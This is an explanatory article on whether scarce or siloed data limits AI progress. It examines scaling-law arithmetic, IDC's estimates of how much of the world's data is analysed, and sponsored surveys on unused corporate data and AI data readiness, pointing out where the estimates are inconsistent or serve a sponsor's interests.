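# Data scarcity and data silos as limits on AI: how much data goes unused, why, and who gains from holding it

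## What does it mean to say that data limits AI?

Training data is the set of examples a machine-learning system learns from, such as web pages and books for a language model, captioned photographs for an image generator, or past payments for a fraud detector. Progress in AI also depends on algorithms and the chips that run them, and researchers and executives have argued for several years over which of these inputs will limit it. Some of those who think it will be data say that developers have nearly used up the good public text. Others accept this but are more hopeful, because they think that companies, hospitals and governments hold far more data than the public web does and that AI would improve if developers could use it.

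### Tokens, training stages and kinds of data

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a study from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one token equals about 0.8 English words, so 15 trillion tokens are about 12 trillion words. The study measures data in tokens rather than words because words have no clear boundaries in some languages or in computer code. It also avoids measuring by storage size, which can vary by orders of magnitude with the method of compression. Images and video have no natural count in text tokens, so the study had to convert them into a text equivalent.

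Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next in a text, and the training software then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer.

Later stages of training use much less data, and developers choose it with more care. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, says the largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. "Mid-training" on longer and better documents took about 1.9 trillion. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a verifier scores the outcome.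 The last stage was fine-tuning on demonstrations, for which the recipe specifies 330 billion tokens. The gap is wider for Olmo 3, another open model, which used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and 45 billion for everything after mid-training, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

Fifteen trillion tokens is a common size for a pretraining dataset, though not the largest. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) lists about 15 trillion tokens for the Apertus model, 15.6 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3. Readers can't tell from these counts how much of the text people wrote. The K2-Horizon team produced roughly 10 trillion of its pretraining tokens synthetically, using models or programs.

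Language models learn mostly from unstructured data, such as prose, images, sound and video, which has no fixed fields. A structured record puts each value in a defined place, as a bank's ledger does with date, amount and account number. A sensor reading may be only a number and a time stamp. Structured records are easy for a database to search but often hard for an outsider to interpret, because the meaning of a column may be explained in a separate manual or known only to an employee. One patient's hospital file can contain all these kinds of data, with blood values in fixed fields, a doctor's notes in free text, an X-ray and hours of output from a heart monitor.

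### Scarce, closed or unusable

Developers who complain of too little data may mean that the data does not exist, which is scarcity in the strict sense. For example, some languages have little written text, and nobody has long-term records of a disease that appeared last month. The remedy is to create data or to learn more from existing data.

Siloing is a different problem, in which the data exists but people outside one team, firm or institution cannot use it. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for using data without exposing it, uses the example of health records in *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*. Hospitals, insurers, biobanks and patients each hold part of the clinical, genetic and wearable-device data that a medical model would need. Measuring more patients would not join those parts together, because that requires somebody to grant access.

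Data can also be openly available but unusable because nobody has labelled it, it is wrong, or nobody can tell where it came from. This is true of much of the public web. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers can train on only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly hurting performance. Some data is both inaccessible and unusable. If a hospital opened its archive, access alone might achieve little, because the files could be full of local codes that no outsider can read.

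### The scaling law and the data floor

The quantitative case that data limits a model rests on scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The best known comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens and fitted this equation:

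L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For a single prediction, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. If that probability was 1, the loss is 0, and if it was one half, the loss is about 0.69. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. Many words could sensibly end the sentence "she opened the", for example. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, about the uncertainty of an even choice among five or six tokens. A/N^a is the penalty for a model's limited size, which keeps it short of the perfect predictor even with perfect training. B/D^b is the penalty for training on a finite sample of text. A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents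 a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

Now hold the data fixed and let the model grow. A/N^a shrinks toward zero. Nothing happens to B/D^b, because N does not appear in it, so the loss approaches E + B/D^b and cannot go below it. That is the data floor. In the 2022 fit, B is 410.7 and b is 0.28, which makes the data term about 0.084 at 15 trillion tokens and about 0.036 at 300 trillion. With the other constants from the same fit (A is 406.4 and a is 0.34), the formula gives these losses:

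| Parameters | Loss at 15 trillion tokens | Loss at 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.857 | 1.810 |
| 1 trillion | 1.808 | 1.760 |
| 10 trillion | 1.789 | 1.742 |
| No limit (the floor) | 1.774 | 1.726 |

With 15 trillion training tokens, increasing a model from 70 billion to 1 trillion parameters lowers its loss by about 0.05. Adding more parameters after that would lower it by at most another 0.034. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on twenty times as much data instead brings its loss almost as low as that of the trillion-parameter model trained on the smaller set. Data also has steeply diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.28, halving the data term, the part of the loss due to limited data, takes about twelve times as many tokens.

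Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from their training runs that the number of training tokens should double each time model size doubles. They tested this rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

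Under this rule, a shortage of data would hurt even a developer with unlimited money for chips. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the number of tokens (D), so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about ten times as many of each. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this balance hardly shifts as budgets grow, because the two exponents are nearly equal in practice.

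The constants are less reliable than the rule. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a graph in the 2022 paper and could not reproduce its fit. The original team confirmed that the main cause was that its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit puts E at 1.8172, B at 2085.43 and b at 0.3658. With these values, the data term is about 0.032 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.011 at 300 trillion, so the same twentyfold increase in data gives less than half the improvement predicted by the original fit.

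Both fits also extrapolate far beyond the experiments, none of which used more than about 500 billion tokens. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard method's answer. When they projected these rival fits to 300 times the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the 2022 method's predictions get worse the further it extrapolates. The form of the equation implies a data floor, because the penalties add up, but the height of that floor is much less certain.

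The equation also has no term for data quality, repetition, or the addition of a new kind of data, such as hospital records added to web pages. D counts tokens from one fixed mixture of text, each seen once. L measures error in predicting text, so a lower L does not show which new tasks a model can do.

### From "peak data" to an argument about access

On 13 December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver that pretraining as the field knew it "will unquestionably end". He said that compute was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet", according to Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024). Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reported that he argued the field had reached "peak data" and compared data to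 a fossil fuel. He named two ways forward, AI-generated data and models that evaluate several answers before choosing one.

Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, went further a few weeks later. "The cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training," he said in an interview that Fortune covered in *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data* (Rogelberg, 2025). Musk too expected synthetic data to fill the gap. Although people often quote the two remarks together, Musk's claim covers everything people know, so a large private store of knowledge not yet used in training would refute it. Sutskever was talking about the internet, and his claim could be true however much data is in private hands.

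The fullest statement of the opposing view is an essay that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published in September 2025. Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI Through Attribution-Based Control*, call the shortage "an access problem rather than a scarcity problem". Both have a stake in that diagnosis. Andrew Trask is executive director of OpenMined as well as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Lacey Strahm is OpenMined's head of policy. OpenMined builds data-access technology of the kind that the essay asks the US government to fund. Their argument runs as follows:

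1. The capability of AI systems grows with the data that developers train them on.
2. Developers have used up nearly all the suitable public data.
3. Far more data exists, and AI developers do not use it.
4. The obstacle is access: those who hold the data will not, or may not, share it.
5. Opening access would therefore raise capability.

Trask and Strahm support the first premise by interpreting AI history as a series of gains in data. ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, set off the boom in image recognition. Word2vec, a technique for turning words into lists of numbers, let language models process far more text. They describe the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a simplification of an older design, made mainly so that it could process more data. DeepMind rose to prominence by generating data from Atari games and later from Go. Generative adversarial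 networks, an earlier kind of image generator, became popular by training models to produce their own data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback gathered data from customers and paid workers, and OpenAI's first GPT models advanced through larger collections of text, with no fundamental change to the Transformer. Trask and Strahm grant that chips and algorithms were crucial, but compare a bigger computing cluster without more data to a huge truck carrying a sedan's worth of fuel.

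The word "data" covers different kinds of things in that list. ImageNet's makers created it for wide use, and nobody needs an owner's permission to use positions from a game of Go. The history is therefore relevant to premise 1 but hardly at all to premise 4. For premise 3, Trask and Strahm compare the few hundred terabytes in the largest known training sets with about 180 zettabytes of digitised data worldwide. For premise 4, they argue that owners lose control over any copy of their data. They propose to fix this with attribution-based control, a design in which owners decide which AI outputs their data supports.

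Premises 2 and 3 are factual, and one could in principle settle them by counting once "suitable" and "use" are defined. Sutskever and Musk would accept premise 2, but Musk's remark, taken literally, contradicts premise 3.

Premises 1 and 4 are causal. Premise 1 requires that adding data makes systems more capable. A record of data and capability rising together is not enough to establish this, because chips and algorithms improved over the same years. Premise 4 requires that the data goes unused because access is restricted. It would fail if developers with full access left most of the data alone because they had no use for it. The conclusion is a causal prediction, and it also depends on an unstated premise that the closed data contains something models can learn from and have not already learned elsewhere.

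## How much of the world's data is ever analysed?

The best-known estimate is that half a percent of the world's data is analysed. It comes from *The Digital Universe in 2020* (Gantz and Reinsel, 2012), an attempt to measure all the data that people and machines created, copied and consumed in a single year. Gantz and Reinsel worked for the market-research firm IDC, and EMC, a data-storage company, paid for the study.

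### The half-percent figure

IDC's total, which it called the digital universe, was 2.8 zettabytes for 2012, according to EMC's press release on the study, *New Digital Universe Study Reveals Big Data Gap* (2012). A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes, or 1,000 exabytes. Gantz and Reinsel estimated that 643 exabytes, or 23% of the total, would be useful for analysis if it were first tagged with descriptions, such as the names of the people in a photograph. In another passage they put the useful share at 25%. They put the tagged share at 3% and the analysed share at 0.5%.

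The report is inconsistent about its 3% figure for tagged data. The executive summary applies it to the whole digital universe, which would mean 84 exabytes, but a later chapter applies it to "the potentially useful data", which would mean 19 exabytes. The summary applies the 0.5% figure for analysed data to the whole digital universe, so the amount analysed is 14 exabytes, less than either total for tagged data.

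The two readings suggest different problems, assuming that people analysed only tagged data. If they tagged 84 exabytes, they left five sixths of it unanalysed even though it was ready. If they tagged 19 exabytes, they analysed nearly three quarters of it, and the problem was that they had tagged too little.

The same confusion affects the 0.5% figure. If it is a share of all data, people analysed 14 exabytes, which is about 2.2% of the useful data, assuming everything they analysed was useful. RCR Wireless News' *Big data gap* reported it as a share of the useful data, which would mean people analysed about 3 exabytes, or 0.1% of all data.

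Gantz and Reinsel don't define "analyzed" or explain how they arrived at 0.5%. Readers can't tell, for example, whether an e-mail examined by a spam filter counts as analysed. They also used the word "useful" loosely. In one place they expected that up to 33% of the data in 2020 "might be valuable if analyzed", and in another that a third of it "will have Big Data value" once tagged and analysed. EMC had an interest in the more confident version, and in its release an executive called the company "uniquely positioned" to help customers get value out of their data.

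### What IDC counts

IDC estimates the size of the digital universe with a model instead of measuring it directly. *The Digitization of the World* (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018), a white paper that the disk-drive maker Seagate paid for, describes the method. IDC estimates how many devices of more than 70 kinds are in use, from phones and televisions to petrol pumps and surveillance cameras. It then calculates how much data they create, capture, copy and consume, and adds up the results. By 2018 IDC had renamed the total the Global DataSphere and put it at 33 zettabytes. The first study in the series, *The Expanding Digital Universe* (Gantz, Reinsel and colleagues, 2007), gave 161 exabytes for 2006.

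Much of this data disappears almost at once. The 2012 total included unrecorded phone calls, television pictures watched but not saved, packets passing through routers, and surveillance images overwritten by newer ones. Much of the rest is copies. Gantz and Reinsel (2010) estimated in *The Digital Universe Decade* that nearly 75% of the digital world was a copy of something else. In May 2020 IDC put the ratio of unique data to copied and consumed data at about 1 to 9 and expected it to reach 1 to 10 by 2024.

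Because that total counts copies, any analysed share looks small. If a million households stream a 5-gigabyte film, they add 5 million gigabytes to the year's total, and analysing the film itself would cover a millionth of that. At a ratio of 1 to 9 between original and copied data, analysing every original byte in the world once would cover only 10% of the DataSphere.

Analysing data can increase the total amount of it. David Reinsel, who ran the DataSphere programme, said that people were increasingly reprocessing the same data and that this was lowering the share of data that is unique (BigDATAwire, 2020). A company that copies its sales database into an analysis tool adds to both the total and the analysed part.

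Counting in bytes also gives video far more weight than text. According to IDC, most of the data from connected devices comes from video equipment such as surveillance cameras. Gantz and colleagues described their 161 exabytes as about 3 million times the information in all the books ever written, which puts those books at roughly 54,000 gigabytes. Analysing all of them would cover about two millionths of one percent of the 2012 digital universe.

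The total is also uncertain. In 2010, IDC forecast that it would be 35 zettabytes for the year 2020. IDC raised that forecast to 40 in 2012, 44 in 2014 and 59 in May 2020. In March 2021, IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* reported 64.2. The pandemic accounts for part of the last increase, because people at home watched more video and made more video calls. But IDC also said it had "refined portions of its assumptions and calculations" for the new edition.

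The journalist Bennett, in *Zettabytes of rubbish data*, notes that the result far exceeded the forecast of 44 zettabytes. He is not much troubled that storage was growing more slowly than data, because he thinks much of what people store is worthless: duplicates, empty files, and temporary files that nobody deleted. He says unnamed experts once found that up to 90% of stored data was rubbish.

These annual totals measure the data created in a year, not the amount that exists at a given time, though the trade press has confused the two. StorageNewsletter's *Total WW Storage Data at 6.8ZB in 2020, Up 17% From 2019* (2020) printed a correction from IDC, which explained that the DataSphere measures data created but not necessarily stored, while the StorageSphere measures the world's storage capacity. That capacity was only 6.7 zettabytes in 2020. Statista projects that people and machines will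 create, copy and consume more than 180 zettabytes in 2025, which matches IDC's 64.2 zettabytes growing at 23% a year for five years. Trask and Strahm's figure of about 180 zettabytes for the world's digitised data appears to be this projection. If so, it covers one year's data, most of which nobody keeps.

### IDC's later estimates

IDC repeated its study for 2013, again with funding from EMC. EMC's *Digital Universe Invaded By Sensors* (2014) put the total at 4.4 zettabytes, classed 22% of this as useful, and reported that less than 5% of the useful part had been analysed. At most 1.1% of the data, or about 48 exabytes, had therefore been analysed.

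The apparent doubling from 0.5% in a year may not be real, because "less than 5%" is only an upper limit and the 2.2% implied by the 2012 study would also fit under it. The release defines useful data loosely, as "data that could be analyzed". EMC described the unanalysed remainder as "lost as dark matter", but noted in the same release that most of the world's data is transient, like a Netflix stream or a video game session, and needs no storage.

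In *Data Age 2025*, a 2017 white paper sponsored by Seagate, IDC forecast that the amount of data "subject to data analysis" would grow fiftyfold to 5.2 zettabytes in 2025, and that AI systems would touch 1.4 zettabytes of it. Seagate's *Total Worldwide Data Will Swell to 163ZB by 2025* (2017) put all data in 2025 at 163 zettabytes, so the forecast shares were about 3.2% for analysis of any kind and 0.9% for AI. Seagate also described the 163 zettabytes as ten times the amount at the time. If both multiples start from the same year, the figures imply that people were then analysing about 0.6% of all data.

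According to IDC, 64.2 zettabytes of data were created or copied in 2020, but people and organisations kept less than 2% of that, at most 1.3 zettabytes, into 2021. The rest was either meant for immediate consumption or held briefly and then overwritten. The share of data kept doesn't show how much was analysed, because a company may archive records for a regulator and never open them, and a factory may analyse a sensor's readings as they arrive and then discard them.

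The share of data that counts as analysed can depend more on which total is used than on how much analysis people do. If people analysed 0.5% of the DataSphere in 2020, the share IDC estimated for 2012, they analysed about 0.32 zettabytes. If all of that was unique data, it was about 5% of the world's unique data. If all of it was also kept, it was at least a quarter of the data anyone kept.

### What companies report about their own data

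Surveys of companies put the share of data analysed much higher than IDC's global estimates do. They cover data that an organisation holds or could collect, which excludes most streamed films and private phone calls. Their weakness is that most depend on managers' guesses.

The research firm Forrester has published two estimates of how much of their data companies analyse, and the two are hard to reconcile. In a survey described by Forrester (2014), technology executives estimated that their companies analysed only 12% of the data they had. Forrester's *Hadoop Is Data's Darling For A Reason* estimated that 60% to 73% of company data goes unused for analytics, so companies use 27% to 40%. TechCentral.ie's *Forrester names top Hadoop distributions* (2016) dates the second estimate to January 2016.

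Companies are unlikely to have more than doubled the share of data they analyse in two years. Forrester more probably asked a different question or calculated the answer differently, but the later post gives no method. Both figures come from pages promoting Forrester's reviews of products based on Hadoop, open-source software for storing and processing large amounts of data across many computers. The later post advises readers to "Get Hadoop".

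Other surveys cover dark data, which usually means data that an organisation stores but does not use, or does not know it has. Veritas, which sells data backup and management software, hired the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 2,550 senior IT decision-makers in 22 countries. On average, they classed 52% of stored data as dark, 33% as redundant, obsolete or trivial, and 15% as critical to the business. Veritas (2016) added the first two groups together for its headline figure of 85%.

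But dark data in this survey means data of unknown value. A spreadsheet that an accountant opens every day would count as dark if the IT department had never classified it. The 85% therefore does not measure how much data goes unused.

Only one of these estimates is based on files instead of opinions. Veritas' *Data Genomics Index* (2016) analysed metadata, including when each file last changed, from tens of billions of files that the company's customers held in 2015. It found that 41% of the data had not been modified in three years. The sample covered around 100 companies, according to *Ancient data storage costs corporates cash* (Head, 2016).

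An unmodified file, such as a signed contract or a finished manual, can still have readers. But Veritas also described the same data as not "touched" in three years, and Head wrote that nobody had used it. Every company in the sample was a customer for Veritas's file-analysis products, so the sample was not random. Veritas said that an organisation with 10 million gigabytes could be spending up to $20.5 million a year on unmodified data.

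Splunk's *The State of Dark Data* puts the share of data that is dark at 55%. Splunk, which sells software for searching and analysing machine-generated records, sponsored the underlying survey of about 1,350 business and IT managers in seven countries, which ran from October 2018 to January 2019. Its definition of dark data includes data that an organisation doesn't know it has, and managers have no good way to estimate that amount.

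The report also mixes up data that companies store and ignore with data they never capture. In one place it gives 60% as the share of respondents who say that half or more of their organisation's data is dark, and in another as the share who say that more than half of it "is not captured". Answers varied a good deal by country, with 42% of respondents in France thinking that at least three quarters of their data was dark, compared with 15% in China.

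Seagate's *Rethink Data* (2020) separates collecting data from using it. IDC surveyed 1,500 people at medium-sized and large companies for Seagate in December 2019 and January 2020. They estimated that their organisations collected 56% of the data potentially available from their operations and used 57% of what they collected. Multiplying the two gives the report's headline result, that companies use 32% of the data available to them.

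The first guess is especially unreliable because the amount of data a company could collect has no obvious limit. A factory could always add another sensor or take readings more often. The second guess is about data the company already has, so respondents could estimate it more reliably. Seagate, which makes its money from storage, had a reason to draw attention to both gaps.

The most recent figure comes from a talk in Riyadh by Ana Paula Assis, an IBM senior vice president, reported by Nolan (2025) in *Business models need to be transformed to unlock AI's true potential*. "We project, or we assess," Assis said, that AI touches only 1% of the data in corporate applications in companies' own data centres. Assis gave no method, and IBM sells AI software and services. The figure also doesn't count data analysed without AI, such as loan records that a bank totals every night with an ordinary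 database query.

### Why the figures don't form a trend

The table below lists the estimates by date. Where a source reported only the unused share, the table shows 100% minus that share.

| Source | Share | What is counted | What "analysed" means | How measured | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gantz and Reinsel, 2012 | 0.5% | All data created, copied and consumed in 2012 | Analysed, with no definition | IDC estimate, no method given | EMC |
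| Forrester, early 2014 | 12% | Data that companies already have | Analysed, with no definition | Executives' estimates | No sponsor named |
| EMC, April 2014 | Under 5% of useful data, so up to 1.1% of all | All data created and copied in 2013 | Analysed, with no definition | IDC estimate, no method given | EMC |
| Forrester, January 2016 | 27% to 40% | All data within a company | Used for analytics | No method given | No sponsor named |
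| Veritas, February 2016 | 59% | Stored files of about 100 companies | Modified in the past three years | File metadata | Veritas |
| Veritas, March 2016 | 15% | Data that organisations store | Identified as business-critical | Survey of 2,550 IT decision-makers | Veritas |
| IDC, 2017 | 3.2% | All data in 2025 | Subject to analysis | Forecast | Seagate |
| Splunk, 2018–19 | 45% | An organisation's data, including data it doesn't know about | Known and used | Survey of about 1,350 managers | Splunk |
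| Seagate, 2019–20 | 32% | Data available to a company, collected or not | Put to work | Survey of 1,500 managers and IT staff | Seagate |
| IDC, March 2021 | Under 2% | All data created or copied in 2020 | Kept into 2021 | IDC model | No sponsor named |
| IBM, in Nolan, October 2025 | 1% | Data in corporate applications in companies' own data centres | Touched by AI | No method given | IBM |

These estimates of the share of data used rise from 0.5% in 2012 to 59% in early 2016, then fall to 1% by 2025, almost entirely because they measure different things. The estimates near 1% or below mostly compare the data analysed with everything that passes through the world's devices, or count only the use of AI. The higher estimates cover company data and accept looser evidence of use, in one case only that a file had changed.

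The IDC estimates are more alike, but they can't be read as a trend either, because the 2012 figure is a single number, the 2013 figure is an upper limit, and the 2025 figure is a forecast. IDC also revised its model over that period.

Even a consistent series of estimates could mislead, because the analysed share depends on how much video people watch. BigDATAwire reported that in 2020 the pandemic slightly slowed the creation of new data but sharply increased consumption. If analysts had analysed as much data as in 2019, it would have been a smaller share of the DataSphere.

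The argument that AI developers are missing out on a great store of unused data needs a narrower measure. It should show how much of the data that somebody still holds, excluding copies, has already been used. None of these studies provides that. The closest is the second answer in the Seagate survey, in which managers guessed that their companies used 57% of the data they collected. That estimate leaves 43% largely unused, far less than the 99.5% in the famous statistic.

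## Why does most stored data go unanalysed inside organisations?

Organisations leave data unanalysed for several reasons, only some of which are failures. A company may have lost track of a useful file, or it may be storing records it has no use for because the law requires it. The share of data that goes unused, such as the 43% implied by managers' answers to Seagate's survey, therefore doesn't show how much an organisation would gain by analysing more.

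### Data that nobody knows about or needs

Often the people who could use the data don't know it exists. The technology consultant Brown (2026) describes how this happens in *AI Didn't Invent Your Data Problem*. A team buys its own project-management tool, or keeps its own web analytics platform while the IT department runs a different one. The records end up on laptops and in suppliers' clouds, and combining two reports takes a lot of spreadsheet work. What team members tell each other in these tools never reaches a system the company owns, so an analyst who joins later can't find it.

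Other data has an owner who knows about it but has no reason to open it. US securities rules require brokers to keep business e-mails for at least three years in case a regulator asks for them, but most of those messages would not interest an analyst. A company that backs up its customer database every night and keeps each copy for a month has about thirty versions of nearly the same data, and analysing all of them would add little to analysing one.

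### Data that is hard to read or combine

Much of what organisations know is in free text, scans or paper. Accenture's *AI-ready data* (2026) describes a hotel chain whose booking system treated rooms as broad categories and stored guests' preferences for a floor, view or balcony as free-text notes. The chain had this information for years but found it hard to honour or price specific requests. It earned extra revenue after it turned the preferences into fields that guests could book. In Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *Taming the Complexity of AI Data Readiness*, Beena Ammanath of the consultancy Deloitte says an older manufacturer probably still has some engineering drawings on paper.

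Structured data can be hard to combine because two systems describe the same thing differently. In the same report, Teresa Tung of Accenture notes that a price of $10 could be in US or Australian dollars, for one unit or a bulk order, and may no longer be valid. Similarly, a hospital's billing system might list a patient as Maria Garcia Lopez while its laboratory lists her as M. Lopez. The hospital will split her history in two if it links only identical names, but may merge her with somebody else if it links everyone who shares a surname and a birth date.

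Names of diseases change too. Liver specialists recently renamed a severe form of fatty liver disease from NASH to MASH. Far, Ayati and colleagues had to allow for both names when they looked for the disease in clinic notes at the University of California, San Francisco, for *Large Language Models can Identify the Presence of MASH* (2025).

### Errors, missing histories and privacy rules

Some records are wrong or contradict themselves. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) studied notes from a Stanford lung clinic. In several notes, the history section recorded a worsening cough while the assessment called the patient clinically stable, partly because doctors had carried text forward from earlier visits.

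Data in fixed fields also contains errors. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a 2026 study in radiation oncology, reports that about 7.5% of the routine data in its test set did not match the values that reviewers found.

Even a correct record may be unusable if nobody knows where it came from. A bank's database might have a column called "risk score" but no record of the formula behind it. If the scores jump in 2019, an analyst can't tell whether customers became riskier or somebody changed the formula. Sesh Iyer of Boston Consulting Group told Harvard Business Review Analytic Services that companies, especially in regulated industries, must be able to show that their data came from the right place.

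Privacy law can stop an organisation from putting data it already holds to a new use, even internally. The EU's data protection regulation generally forbids organisations to use personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for, with exceptions that include research. For example, an insurer that collected medical details to settle claims can't simply use them to target advertisements.

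Researchers also face ethical, privacy and regulatory requirements. Chen and colleagues needed approval from an ethics board, which waived the requirement for patients' consent, and privacy agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before they could send those companies any notes. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, excluded two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen, for regulatory reasons despite favourable reports about them.

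### When preparing the data costs more than it is worth

Organisations can solve most of these problems by spending money, so they have to compare the cost with the likely gain. Analysis is worthwhile if p × V is greater than C, where p is the chance of a useful finding, V is the value of that finding and C is the cost of solving the problems and analysing the data.

Suppose a hospital wants to extract one measurement from each of 100,000 old clinic notes, link the results to later admissions, and look for patients it could have treated earlier. Far and colleagues put manual review at about 20 notes an hour, so the reading would take about 5,000 hours. The other numbers in this example are invented. Reading the notes costs $250,000 at $50 an hour, linking the records costs $60,000, and legal and ethical review costs $20,000, for a total of $330,000. If the hospital has a 10% chance of a finding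 that would save it $1 million, the expected gain is $100,000, so the analysis isn't worth its cost. The project would need a 33% chance of success to break even.

If organisations reason like this, their unanalysed data is probably worth less, on average, than the data they have analysed. A shop will study its sales before its car park footage. But managers have to guess p and V before anyone has looked at the data, and they may guess badly. A pilot can improve their guesses, and reading 500 of the notes would cost only $1,250. The hospital's calculation also leaves out any benefit to patients elsewhere.

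Particle physicists discard most of their data on purpose. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second inside each of the two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS. A record of one crossing takes up about a megabyte, so each detector would need to store about 40 terabytes a second to keep everything. Fast electronics therefore select at most about 100,000 crossings a second that show signs of interesting events, such as a very energetic particle. Software then keeps a few thousand of these, or roughly one in 10,000 of all crossings.

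The physicists can justify this because they already understand the common kinds of collision very well, and recording billions more would teach them little. They also keep a small random sample to check what the selection misses. But a new particle could leave a trace that the selection ignores, and nobody could recover it later.

This example doesn't justify every neglected company archive. The detector's electronics briefly examine each crossing before discarding it, whereas many companies have never looked at their old files and have no well-tested theory to predict what is in them.

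### What managers reported in the 2026 surveys

Several firms that sell data products or services published surveys in 2026 on how ready companies' data is for AI. Two of them reported a figure of 7%, but Brown points out that they measured different things.

In October 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, a commercial research unit of the magazine's publisher, surveyed 231 members of the magazine's audience who were involved in data decisions at organisations that were at least exploring AI. Cloudera, which sells data-management software, sponsored the study. Of the respondents, 7%, or about 16 people, rated their organisation's data as completely ready for AI adoption. Another 15% called it almost completely ready, 51% somewhat ready, and 27% not very or not at all ready. Cloudera's press release (2026) presented the 7% of respondents as 7% of enterprises. It could just as accurately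 have reported that 73% of respondents thought their data at least somewhat ready.

The respondents' most common difficulties in preparing data were "siloed data and the difficulty of integrating data sources" (56%), lack of a clear data strategy (44%), and data quality or bias (41%). The first answer combines two problems, since respondents might choose it because another department refuses access or because two databases they can access use incompatible fields.

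Accenture surveyed executives at 2,000 companies in 15 countries and judged that 7% of the companies had the data capabilities needed to use advanced AI at scale. Accenture sells consulting on building these capabilities. It estimates that these companies, which it calls "data reinventors", have operating margins 4.5 percentage points above those of their industry peers. The difference doesn't show that better data raised their profits, because more profitable companies can also afford better data.

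PwC interviewed 50 chief information officers in Germany and, using a different definition, put the share of organisations with the necessary data readiness at 22%, according to XBRL International's *The data readiness bottleneck* (2026). XBRL International promotes a standard for machine-readable financial reports and cited the result to support structured reporting.

Cloudera also commissioned a survey of 1,270 IT leaders between January and March 2026, and the results were much more positive. Researchscape's *4 in 5 enterprises say data access challenges hold back AI* reports that 84% were confident in the accuracy, completeness and alignment of their organisation's data. The magazine survey a few months earlier had asked different people a different question, and only 42% agreed that their organisation had high trust in its AI data. Even among the IT leaders, only 18% of all respondents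 said their data was fully governed, and about 80% said limited access to data was holding back their projects.

Iron Mountain, which stores and digitises company records, hired Vanson Bourne to run a survey on disruption to AI projects. *Data issues stall AI projects at most organisations* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 86% of respondents had AI projects delayed or cancelled because of data issues in the past 12 months. Disconnected systems or departmental silos were an obstacle for 56%, and old formats or physical archives for 53%. Seventy percent said they could not effectively track where the data in their AI models came from and how it moved.

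The 86% includes anything from a short delay to a cancelled project. *AI projects stalling because organisations aren't data-ready* (Page, 2026) adds that 38% had significant delays or complete cancellations, but it is unclear whether that means 38% of all respondents or only of those affected. Neither article gives the number of respondents.

CBINEWS's *Cloudera 最新报告* (2026) reports an even higher figure from a third survey, Cloudera's June 2026 poll of 1,500 data and infrastructure specialists. It found that 95% of organisations had delayed or cancelled AI projects in the past year because of governance, compliance or regulation.

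Surveys like these are reasonable evidence of which problems managers run into. Two sponsors with different products both found silos at the top of the list, and respondents had no obvious reason to invent them. The surveys are much weaker evidence that bad data stops AI projects, because they don't show how many projects without AI were also late, or whether the delayed projects would have succeeded with better data. It is also easier for a manager to blame the data than to admit that the project was a poor idea. The obstacles the sponsors publicised don't include data that wasn't worth preparing, and reporting that obstacle would not help them sell their products.

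Researchers outside these firms have mostly relied on interviews. Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers for *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND. They identified a lack of adequate data as one of five main causes of failure, but the most common was that leaders misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem they wanted AI to solve. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who build AI systems in fields such as health and farming for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes damage much later in a project. Neither sample was random, and Sambasivan and colleagues worked at Google, which, unlike RAND, sells data software.

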